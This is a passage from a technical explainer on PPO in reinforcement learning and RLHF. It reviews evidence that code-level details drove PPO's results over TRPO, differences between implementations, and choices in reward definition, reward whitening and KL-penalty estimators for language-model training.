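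Two other Chinese companies published their own methods. MiniMax trained M1 (2025) with CISPO, which caps the weight the probability ratio gives a token but never removes the token's gradient altogether, which PPO's clip can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reused the method from the company's earlier k1.5 model. This method compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt and has no value model.

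| Model | Preference rewards | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO | PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | GRPO |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Not stated | GRPO |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | CISPO | CISPO |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot's own method | Moonshot's own method |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO | Modified GRPO |

PPO with a value model appears only in the oldest row of this table, but PPO has also influenced other methods. GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective, and CISPO is a reaction to it. Several of these companies have since released newer models, so the table is a better guide to how methods changed up to the end of 2025 than to current practice.

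The two companies that did most to spread PPO now reveal much less. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), its first reasoning model, mentions large-scale reinforcement learning without naming the algorithm, and Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) does not name the optimiser either. These documents therefore don't show whether either company still uses PPO. The table does not cover the whole field, because some of the most capable models are missing from it.

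OpenRLHF and verl, two public libraries for reinforcement learning on many processors, both offer full PPO with a value model, alongside GRPO and other methods that don't use one. TRL, Hugging Face's library, keeps its DPO and GRPO trainers in the main part but has moved its PPO trainer to an experimental section, where the developers promise less stability. In 2026, people who want to run PPO don't have to write it from scratch, but they have to choose a library more carefully than DPO or GRPO users do.

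## How much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from code details

In 2017 Schulman and colleagues reported that PPO beat TRPO on almost all of their simulated robotics tasks. This lead could have come from the clipped objective, which was the main difference between the algorithms as published, or from adjustments in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper hardly mentioned and OpenAI's TRPO code lacked. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of these adjustments and concluded that they produced most of PPO's lead. Their results support that conclusion, but not their further claim that the choice of algorithm made no significant difference.

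### The same algorithm in different codebases

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) had already given good reason to suspect that code details affected results. It compared TRPO implementations from three codebases, all run with the same settings. The table gives the average reward per episode over five runs, with standard errors, for a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged robot (Hopper).

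| Algorithm and code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original 2015 code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab library | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines library | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines library | 2201 ± 323 | 2790 ± 62 |

According to Henderson and colleagues, the PPO paper used the Baselines version of TRPO. On HalfCheetah, PPO leads that version by about 2,000 points but leads the original TRPO code by only 262, less than PPO's own standard error. The Baselines TRPO has the highest score on Hopper, so it wasn't simply broken.

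Five runs are also too few to compare algorithms reliably. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), several well-known codebases include a routine that searches for the best seed.

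### Nine details in OpenAI's code

Engstrom and colleagues went through the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines and listed nine adjustments, which they call "code-level optimizations".

Two of these code details change the rewards. *Reward scaling* keeps a rolling total, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that total so far. *Reward clipping* cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Similarly, *observation normalisation* gives the robot's observations a mean of zero and a variance of one, and *observation clipping* cuts off extreme values.

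The networks start with random weights drawn by *orthogonal initialisation*, scaled differently for different layers. Between layers they use *tanh activations*, which squash each number to between −1 and 1.

The last three details affect the training steps. *Learning-rate annealing* lowers the learning rate as the run goes on. *Global gradient clipping* shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5. *Value clipping* replaces the squared error of the value model with

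$$L^{V} = \max\Big[\big(V_\theta - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,\;\big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\theta,\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier forecast for the same state. The value model then gains nothing by moving its forecast more than $\epsilon$ towards the target in one batch.

Almost any policy-gradient method can use these adjustments, so comparing PPO with them to TRPO without them mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the adjustments.

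### Switching four details on and off

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test every combination of four details, with value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each on or off, for a total of 16 configurations. They trained PPO in each configuration on the simulated robots Humanoid and Walker2d, using five seeds and a range of learning rates. For each configuration they kept the learning rate with the best average reward, which left 80 agents per robot to compare.

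Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a large effect, and the highest scores required all three. Value clipping did not show a similar benefit. Each configuration had its own learning rate, so a rate that suited only the standard code can't explain the result.

### Crossing the algorithm with the details

In their main experiment, Engstrom and colleagues varied the algorithm and the code details separately. They removed the details from PPO to make PPO-M (for "minimal") and added similar details to TRPO to make TRPO+. Together with standard PPO and TRPO, these cover all four combinations. Each estimate comes from at least 80 trained agents, far more than the usual handful, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

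| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO without details (PPO-M) | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO without details | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| TRPO with details (TRPO+) | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2867 [2701, 3024] | 2371 [2316, 2424] | 831 [798, 869] |

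Standard PPO scores 501 points higher than standard TRPO on Walker2d, 470 higher on Hopper and 220 higher on Humanoid. There are two ways to work out how much of this lead comes from code details, and they give different answers.

Code details account for at least half of PPO's lead over TRPO on all three tasks, whether measured by removing them from PPO or by adding them to TRPO. Removing them from PPO eliminates its lead on Walker2d, leaving it 56 points behind TRPO, and cuts the lead by 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. Adding them to TRPO closes 52% of the original gap on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper. On Humanoid, it raises TRPO's score by 444 points, twice the original gap, and puts TRPO well ahead of PPO.

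### Did the algorithm make any difference?

Engstrom and colleagues go further, writing that the core algorithm "does not seem to have a significant impact on reward" when the code details are held fixed. Their own intervals contradict this in half of the comparisons.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO minus TRPO, both without details | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| PPO minus TRPO, both with details | +242 | +47 | −224 |
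| Gain from adding details to PPO | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Gain from adding details to TRPO | +259 | +423 | +444 |

With the code details, PPO does better than TRPO on Walker2d and worse on Humanoid, and the two algorithms' intervals don't overlap in either case. Without the details, the Humanoid result reverses and PPO does better, again with no overlap. The choice of algorithm therefore matters, but neither one is consistently better.

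The two algorithms also weren't tuned equally. The researchers used PPO's details unchanged from OpenAI's code, but for TRPO+ they searched for the best combination and added a schedule for TRPO's limit on policy changes. On Humanoid, for example, TRPO+ used gradient clipping at 0.5 and a GAE $\lambda$ of 0.85, while PPO used a $\lambda$ of 0.95 and apparently no gradient clipping. Some of TRPO+'s large lead on Humanoid may come from this extra tuning. PPO's lead on Walker2d is harder to dismiss because it came despite TRPO+'s extra tuning.

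The paper summarises the two effects as "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement". Despite its name, each measure is the larger of two differences, ignoring the sign. For Walker2d, this gives 242 for the algorithm and 557 for the details. True averages would have made the details look even more important. Averaged over both settings of the other factor, switching from TRPO to PPO changes the score by +93 on Walker2d, +73 on Hopper and −68 on Humanoid, while adding the details raises it by 408, 397 and 288 respectively. But averages hide the reversal on Humanoid, so the four separate differences are more informative than either summary.

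### PPO without its clip

Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO's central idea most directly in the last row of the main table, where they removed the clip and again searched for the best combination of details. The unclipped version matched standard PPO on Humanoid and came fairly close on Hopper, where the intervals just overlap. On Walker2d it scored 425 points lower and the intervals are well separated, so the paper's description of "little difference" between the two versions doesn't fit all three tasks.

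The tuned settings suggest how PPO can work without clipping. The best policy learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower than in standard PPO. On Walker2d, for instance, it was 0.0000725 instead of 0.0004. Small steps keep the new policy near the old one, so careful tuning can replace the clip. This fits both the collapse that Schulman and colleagues saw without clipping and Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that RLHF could work without it.

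Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether PPO keeps probability ratios within its clip range. In training runs on Humanoid, the largest ratio regularly exceeded $1+\epsilon$, both with and without the code details. This can happen because the clip only removes a gradient. The largest ratio is also a strict measure, since one extreme action among the 2,048 in a batch is enough to exceed the limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the bound they had set for TRPO, so the policy as a whole wasn't changing too much between updates.

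Without the code details, the KL divergence between successive policies rose throughout training, while with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. The clipped objective was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Learning-rate annealing would produce such a fall, though Engstrom and colleagues did not isolate its effect here.

### A quarter of a million agents

Studying nine details on three robots leaves most of the possible choices untested. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Changing one setting at a time can mislead because the best learning rate, for example, depends on the batch size. If every setting is chosen at random, nearly every run includes at least one choice that ruins it.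 The researchers therefore divided the choices into eight groups, randomised one group at a time, and kept the rest close to OpenAI's defaults.

They trained three agents per configuration and took the median score. To judge an option, they looked at the 95th percentile score among all configurations that used it, which is roughly the score someone would get by trying 20 of those configurations at random and keeping the best.

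Andrychowicz and colleagues' comparison of six objectives supports a larger role for the algorithm than Engstrom and colleagues gave it. PPO's clipped objective was the best on four robots and among the best on the fifth, while the plain policy gradient did worse on all five. The comparison didn't include TRPO, so it doesn't measure PPO's lead over TRPO. It also doesn't quite contradict the good results of unclipped PPO, because agents were scored on their whole learning curve, which rewards fast learning and puts a method that needs a low learning rate at a disadvantage.

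The most surprising result was that making the initial weights in the policy's last layer smaller, so that its first actions hardly depend on what the robot observes, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. The exact scheme for drawing the other weights mattered little. Observation normalisation was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Annealing added 15% on one robot and helped slightly on three others. Gradient clipping gave a small boost, observation clipping gave almost none, and value clipping made results worse at every threshold tried.

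Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend using PPO's objective, starting with a clip range of 0.25, along with GAE with $\lambda = 0.9$, several passes over each batch and no value clipping. They also recommend recalculating the advantages before every pass, because the standard code calculates them only once and they become more outdated with each pass.

Some of this advice may not generalise even within robotics. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that tanh activations worked best and ReLU (a common alternative that sets negative numbers to zero) worked worst. Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU or a close variant usually did best, and replacing tanh with ReLU in PPO's policy network raised its HalfCheetah score from 2201 to 2971. The two teams used different code and default settings, and the best activation apparently depends on them.

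### From 9 details to 37

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gives a considerably longer list. The total is slightly inflated because it includes the clipped objective itself and the variables that the program logs for debugging. Thirteen details apply to PPO in general, nine to Atari games, nine to robots, five to networks with memory and one to actions with several parts. The aim was to reproduce OpenAI's results exactly, so the post does not test each detail separately.

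Some of the 37 implementation details are easy to miss but still matter. The Atari code divides pixel values by 255, and when the post's authors left this out, the policy changed drastically at the first update. The code also presses the "fire" button at the start of games that wait for it. The authors couldn't find a published source for this step, and reportedly nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from.

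OpenAI's own PPO code also changed over time. On the Atari game Breakout, the reported score was 274.8 for the version from the 2017 paper, 114 for a 2018 revision and 409 for the final version from 2020. Researchers who compared a new method with "OpenAI's PPO" could therefore have used very different baselines, depending on the version.

### Five PPO libraries in 2025

Newer libraries haven't removed the problem. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. They tested five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five agents per game. The tests took about 10,000 GPU hours.

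With Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines, half of the agents scored higher than a professional human tester. With RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did. Tianshou's developers traced their poor result to a misleading code example in their repository, which Hundal and colleagues had followed. The cause of RLlib's result remained unknown, and the researchers concede that they may have configured it wrongly. The gap is therefore as much evidence of how easily a competent user can get a bad result as of errors in the algorithms.

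The three good libraries were about equal overall but differed significantly on nine games. A few of these differences may be chance, because 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms. Others are far too large to be chance. On Atlantis, OpenAI Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, more than twice the average of either of the other two. The cause was its maximum episode length, which it took from a different supporting library. When the researchers gave it the same limit as the others, 108,000 frames, its average fell to 0.85 million, slightly below theirs.

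That correction removed the significant differences on three of the nine games. Two other discrepancies in how the code handled gradients did not matter. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested that time limits and value clipping might explain the differences on the other six games.

Hundal and colleagues also showed that such differences between implementations can change a paper's conclusions. They repeated three experiments from *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* on DDPG, another algorithm for controlling robots, using a different library's implementation of the algorithm. They confirmed the paper's advice on batch size, but the recommended network did no better than a smaller one, and the recommended reward scale did no better than the alternatives.

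### Which details carry over to language models?

Of the nine code details that Engstrom and colleagues list, five can be used in RLHF and the other four mostly can't. The middle column below combines their findings with those of Andrychowicz and colleagues and Henderson and colleagues. For reward clipping, it gives the conclusion of the ICLR Blog Track post.

| Detail | Effect on simulated robots | Usable with a language model? |
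|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Large gain | Yes, in a different form |
| Reward clipping | No clear evidence | Yes |
| Value clipping | None, or harmful | Yes |
| Learning-rate annealing | Gain, from small to large | Yes |
| Global gradient clipping | Small gain | Yes |
| Orthogonal initialisation and layer scaling | Large gain, mostly from the policy's last layer | Only for newly added layers |
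| Observation normalisation | Crucial on four of five robots | No |
| Observation clipping | Little or none | No |
| Tanh activations | Results conflict | No |

The details usable in RLHF act on rewards, values, gradients or the learning rate, all of which RLHF has. Reward scaling needs adapting because RLHF has no long stream of rewards to track. One option is to divide the reward model's scores by their standard deviation.

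The other code details depend on building a network from scratch or on feeding it measurements. A language model's inputs are tokens, whose numbers are only labels, so their average and spread have no meaning. Pretraining has already fixed the model's activation functions and replaced its random weights with useful ones. Initialisation still matters for a new output layer, such as the one that turns a language model into a reward model.

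RLHF therefore can't get two of the largest benefits seen on robots, which came from the policy's initial weights and from observation normalisation. The effect sizes that Engstrom and colleagues measured can't be carried over to language models, whose code has its own details, such as how it handles padding and the EOS token.

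## Defining the reward for each token

Several implementation details specific to PPO for language models concern the reward. As described earlier, each token's reward is a KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The formula does not specify where in the response to read the score, what to do with a response that never ends, how to scale the score, or how to estimate the penalty. Some of these choices can reverse the direction in which training pushes the policy.

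### Reading the score at the EOS token

A reward model outputs a number at every token, but only one of them is the score. In the summarisation pipeline that Huang and colleagues built, the score is the number at the EOS token, because the reward model's training loss uses only that position. The numbers at earlier tokens have no defined meaning. In one summary from their paper, the outputs start at −4.87, fall as low as −7.04, and end with −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and the score, 0.65, at the EOS token. Huang and colleagues found that the numbers before the EOS token were almost always negative, whichever policy had written the text, so a program that reads the score a token or two early gives good summaries the wrong reward.

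Responses in a batch have different lengths, so programs add padding tokens to the shorter ones. Huang and colleagues' code finds the EOS token by looking for the first padding token and going back one place. This works only if padding has its own token. GPT-2 came without one, and programmers commonly use the EOS token instead. The code then treats the EOS token at the end of the response as the first padding token and selects the token before it, such as a question mark.

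The two Hugging Face accounts differ on where Stiennon and colleagues' code reads the score. The 2023 post puts it at the token before EOS, while Huang and colleagues put it at EOS itself. Either position can work if the reward model was trained with the same one.

Using the same token for padding and EOS does more damage in supervised fine-tuning. Training code excludes padding from the loss because the model doesn't need to learn to write it, so the code excludes EOS too. The model then never receives a gradient for ending a summary, and it often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token, and their final models did learn to stop.

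Which side the padding is on matters less. Programs pad prompts on the left for text generation so that the response directly follows the prompt, but Huang and colleagues trained their reward models with padding on the right. After they adjusted the code to ignore padding on either side, the average score of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model differed by only 0.0005 between the two layouts.

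### When −1 is a bonus

A response that reaches the length limit has no EOS token, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed reward of −1 to discourage long responses. The rule comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose model always wrote 24 tokens. Their code looked for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut the text there, and gave −1 to any response without one. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues applied the same rule to the EOS token, because the summaries from their released model always end within 48 tokens.

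A score of −1 discourages the responses that receive it only if ordinary responses score higher. Huang and colleagues print summaries of two Reddit posts, one about a relationship and one about a loud television, with scores from their largest reward model.

| Summary | Relationship post | Television post |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Human-written | −1.66 | 1.34 |
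| Same model after PPO | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| Any summary without an EOS token | −1 | −1 |

Both of the supervised model's summaries end properly, but they score 2.4 to 3.0 points below the −1 that an unfinished summary would have received. PPO starts from this model, so on these two posts it would have made stopping less likely. On the first post, even the human-written summary would have scored lower than an unfinished one.

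Two examples can't show how often this happens. The supervised model also had only a billion parameters and probably trained against a smaller reward model than the one that produced these scores. But the spread of the scores suggests that the problem is common. The largest reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on the validation data, and Huang and colleagues shifted them so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The penalty of −1 is therefore only about half a standard deviation below the average human summary. If the human summaries' scores were normally distributed with that spread, about 30% would fall below −1. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, which would put only about 16% of ordinary responses below the penalty.

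The reversed incentive did no lasting harm in this case. Scores rose during PPO, and once most of them were above −1, the fixed reward worked as a penalty again. A more careful approach would be to score a sample of the supervised model's responses before training and choose a constant below nearly all of the scores.

### Normalising the reward model

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues set it by computing the average score of the human-written summaries and subtracting it through the bias of the reward model's last layer. The 2019 code sets the spread as well. It collects responses from the pretrained model, measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and replaces every score $r$ with

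$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the raw scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain $g$ is 0.5 and the bias $b$ is −2.5, so a raw score of 7 becomes 1. According to the Hugging Face post, the code does this both before and after training the reward model.

The bias and the gain have different effects on PPO. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and the value model can learn to predict the constant. It mainly matters for fixed rewards such as the −1 above. The gain changes the objective itself, because

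$$g\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = g\left(r - \frac{\beta}{g}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

Halving all the scores therefore has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$. This makes it misleading to compare values of $\beta$ between projects without knowing the spread of the scores. Huang and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.9, corresponds to about 0.026 for scores with a standard deviation of 1. The 2019 code started at 0.15, which is nearly six times as strong. (The comparison is rough, since the two teams measured the spread on different kinds of text.)

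### Whitening the rewards

The 2019 code rescales the rewards a second time, after it has added the KL penalties. In each minibatch it takes the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of all the per-token rewards and computes

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m.$$

This is whitening without a mean shift. The rewards end up with unit variance but, unlike whitened advantages, keep their original mean.

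Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred these to human-written summaries less often. The difference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length, so whitening seems to have affected length more than quality. GPT-3.5 may also have favoured longer summaries regardless of quality, which would partly explain the lower win rate.

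Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortens the text, but the formula may account for it. Suppose that every summary in a minibatch has 35 tokens and a score of 2, and that the KL penalties are small enough to ignore. Each summary then has 34 rewards of 0 and one of 2, so $m = 0.057$ and $s = 0.333$. Whitening turns the final reward into 5.89 and each zero into −0.114. The total is still 2, but every token before the last now has a negative reward. With the same $m$ and $s$, summaries of other lengths that also score 2 receive quite different totals, higher for shorter summaries and lower for longer ones.

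| Length of summary | Total reward before whitening | Total reward after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2 | 3.72 |
| 35 tokens | 2 | 2.00 |
| 50 tokens | 2 | 0.28 |

This penalty arises because the formula stretches the rewards around their mean instead of around zero. When the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, a reward of zero becomes negative. If the mean were negative, it would become positive, and the policy would gain by writing more. If the formula did not add the mean back, the penalty would be larger, at 0.171 per token. Dividing by $s$ alone would leave zeros at zero. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation, but it predicts the direction that Huang and colleagues observed.

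### A fixed or adaptive KL coefficient

The simplest option is to keep $\beta$ constant, as Huang and colleagues did. This keeps the objective the same throughout training but does not fix how far the policy moves. Two of their smallest models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and produced over-optimised summaries, discussed in a later section.

The 2019 code instead chooses a target for the divergence and adjusts $\beta$ to reach it. After each batch of $n$ responses, it computes

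$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\left(1 + e\,\frac{n}{H}\right),$$

where $H$, the horizon, controls how quickly $\beta$ changes. The Hugging Face post gives a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and a starting $\beta$ of 0.15 for the tasks it reproduced.

Suppose a batch of 512 responses has a measured divergence of 9, which is 50% above the target. The clip limits the error $e$ to 0.2, so the multiplier is $1 + 0.2 \times 512/10{,}000 = 1.01024$, and $\beta$ rises from 0.15 to about 0.1515. A divergence of 3 would lower it to about 0.1485. Because of the clip, a divergence of 90 would have the same effect as one of 9. If the divergence stayed that high, $\beta$ would take about 68 batches, or 35,000 responses, to double, so the controller can correct slow drift but can't stop a sudden collapse.

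An adaptive $\beta$ also doesn't need retuning by hand when the reward model's scale changes, since the controller adjusts it automatically. However, the right target for the divergence depends on the length of the text. A divergence of 6 over 24 tokens is 0.25 per token, and the same drift per token over 1,000 tokens would give 250, so a target that suits short continuations would be extremely strict for long answers.

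### Three estimators of the KL divergence

Both approaches need an estimate of the KL divergence, which programs calculate from the tokens the policy wrote. Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio for one token, $\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)$. The three common estimators are

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

For the three response tokens in the earlier example, they give the following values.

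| Token | Log-ratio $\ell$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.3315 | −0.332 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| he | −0.0426 | −0.043 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| would | 0.6351 | 0.635 | 0.202 | 0.165 |

The plain log-ratio, $k_1$, used in the earlier example, is correct on average but noisy and sometimes negative. The squared version, $k_2$, is never negative, but its average is only approximately the KL divergence. The third, $k_3$, which Schulman described in a 2020 blog post, is never negative and is also correct on average. It adds $e^{-\ell} - 1$ to the log-ratio. Because $e^{-\ell}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which averages exactly 1 over tokens sampled from the policy, the added term leaves the average unchanged. It also cancels much of the noise, since it is large when $\ell$ is very negative.

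This makes $k_3$ an attractive choice for monitoring a run. But training also requires the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimator that gives the right value can give the wrong gradient.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO for RLHF traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. The program treats the penalty as a fixed number, just like the reward model's score, and the policy gradient makes heavily penalised tokens less probable. GRPO popularised the alternative of adding the penalty directly to the loss, where automatic differentiation computes its gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain the difference with one equation. For an estimator $k_t$ at each token, the gradient of its expected total is

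$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t k_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta k_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t k_t\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big].$$

The gradient of the expected KL penalty has two terms. The first comes from how a change in the weights alters the KL estimate for a given response, and the second from how it alters the probability that the policy generates that response. Putting the penalty in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the random choice of tokens, while putting it in the reward produces only the second. With $k_1$, the first term averages to zero, so putting the penalty in the reward gives the correct gradient. With $k_3$, neither term alone gives the correct gradient.

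Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The KL divergence is 0.368, and its slope with respect to A's probability is 2.20. Because the slope is positive, training to reduce the KL penalty lowers A's probability back towards 0.5.

| Estimator | Average value | Slope when placed in the loss | Slope when placed in the reward |
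|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0 | 2.20 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

In the reward, $k_2$ and $k_3$ have the wrong sign and push the policy further from the reference model. For token B, which has become too rare, $k_1$ is −1.61. Because this penalty is negative, it acts as a bonus and makes B more probable again, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. But $k_3$, which is never negative, gives B a penalty of 2.39 and A only 0.14, so B becomes even rarer.

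In the loss, $k_1$ has a gradient that averages to zero. The gradient of $k_3$ has the right direction but the wrong size, because it is the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. The two gradients are similar when the models are close. If A's probability were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the slopes would be 0.405 for the intended divergence and 0.417 for $k_3$.

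Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss usually gives the wrong gradient, and that several open-source programs do this. They cite the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues as one example, but the Hugging Face post shows that the code for that work put the penalty in the reward. Two papers from early 2026, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* and *EMA Policy Gradient*, describe the same mismatch: $k_1$ and $k_3$ give the right value, but $k_2$ gives the right gradient in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also describes a combined estimator that has the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$.

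These results assume that the current policy generated the responses. After PPO's first gradient step on a batch, this is no longer true, and every combination becomes biased to some degree. Weighting each token's estimate by its probability ratio can correct for this one token at a time. Shah and colleagues note that correcting for a whole response requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which becomes very noisy when the text is long.

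### How much the wrong gradient matters

Shah and colleagues tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematical problems with checkable answers. They used RLOO instead of PPO, so the comparison did not involve a value model, and tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and position | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
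|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | No, averages zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | No | Full or partial collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | No, forward KL | Stable |

The collapse with $k_3$ in the reward is consistent with the wrong sign in the two-token example. The instability with $k_1$ in the loss is harder to explain, since a gradient that averages zero should have the same effect as no penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that this gradient still adds noise, and that a larger $\beta$ adds more. Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was more robust, and its stable runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty.

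The same choice caused trouble in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens over several rounds instead of generating them from left to right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimators on these models. With $k_1$, the estimated divergence fell far below zero, which a true KL divergence can't do, and the gradients grew out of control. The paper favours $k_2$, whose gradient is correct.

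Shah and colleagues found that, of the two stable combinations, $k_1$ in the reward consistently outperformed $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on the other subjects (3.7%). The results therefore support an overall advantage more strongly than the idea that a correct gradient mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects.

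Some of the gap may also come from the strength of the penalty. The same $\beta$ doesn't penalise equally strongly in both positions, as the slopes of 2.20 and 4.44 show, and lower values of $\beta$ gave better results in these experiments. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the two explanations. Nothing in these results favours moving PPO's penalty from the reward to the loss, since the traditional arrangement, $k_1$ in the reward, has the correct gradient and did best.

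### Zheng and colleagues' ablations and PPO-max

With a learned reward model, the penalty may determine whether training works at all. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested implementation details on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, using 20,000 prompts that asked for help and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. With a basic version of PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged normally, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its responses became longer and more predictable, and it moved far from the supervised model. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend watching response length, KL divergence and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model) instead of relying on the reward.

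They then changed the details one group at a time.

| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear difference |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | More stable, but some settings still drifted towards collapse |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable over longer training |
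| Entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices | Stable only with careful tuning |
| Different clip ranges for the probability ratio | Little difference |

Reward scaling was one of the most valuable implementation details in Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments, but it had no visible effect here. Tight reward clipping limits how much the policy can gain from an inflated score, but it doesn't remove the incentive to seek one. The KL penalty directly lowers the reward when the policy moves away from the supervised model. As expected, a weaker penalty produced higher rewards and more drift. The entropy bonus worked with the right settings, but changing its clipping threshold by 10% made training fail.

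Zheng and colleagues concluded that constraints on the policy are the key to stable PPO. PPO's own clip, which limits policy changes only within one batch, didn't provide the same stability. They contrast their conclusion with Anthropic's finding that a KL coefficient of 0.001 had no significant effect. The two findings need not conflict, because Anthropic's coefficient was 50 times smaller and the spread of its rewards may have differed.

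Their recommended recipe, PPO-max, combines these settings:

- Normalise and clip the reward model's scores, using the mean and variance of past scores, and then add the KL penalty.
- Start the value model from the reward model, train it before PPO begins, and clip its loss.
- Clip the overall gradient and keep only a small store of recent responses.
- Mix in some ordinary pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues did, to limit the loss of general language ability.

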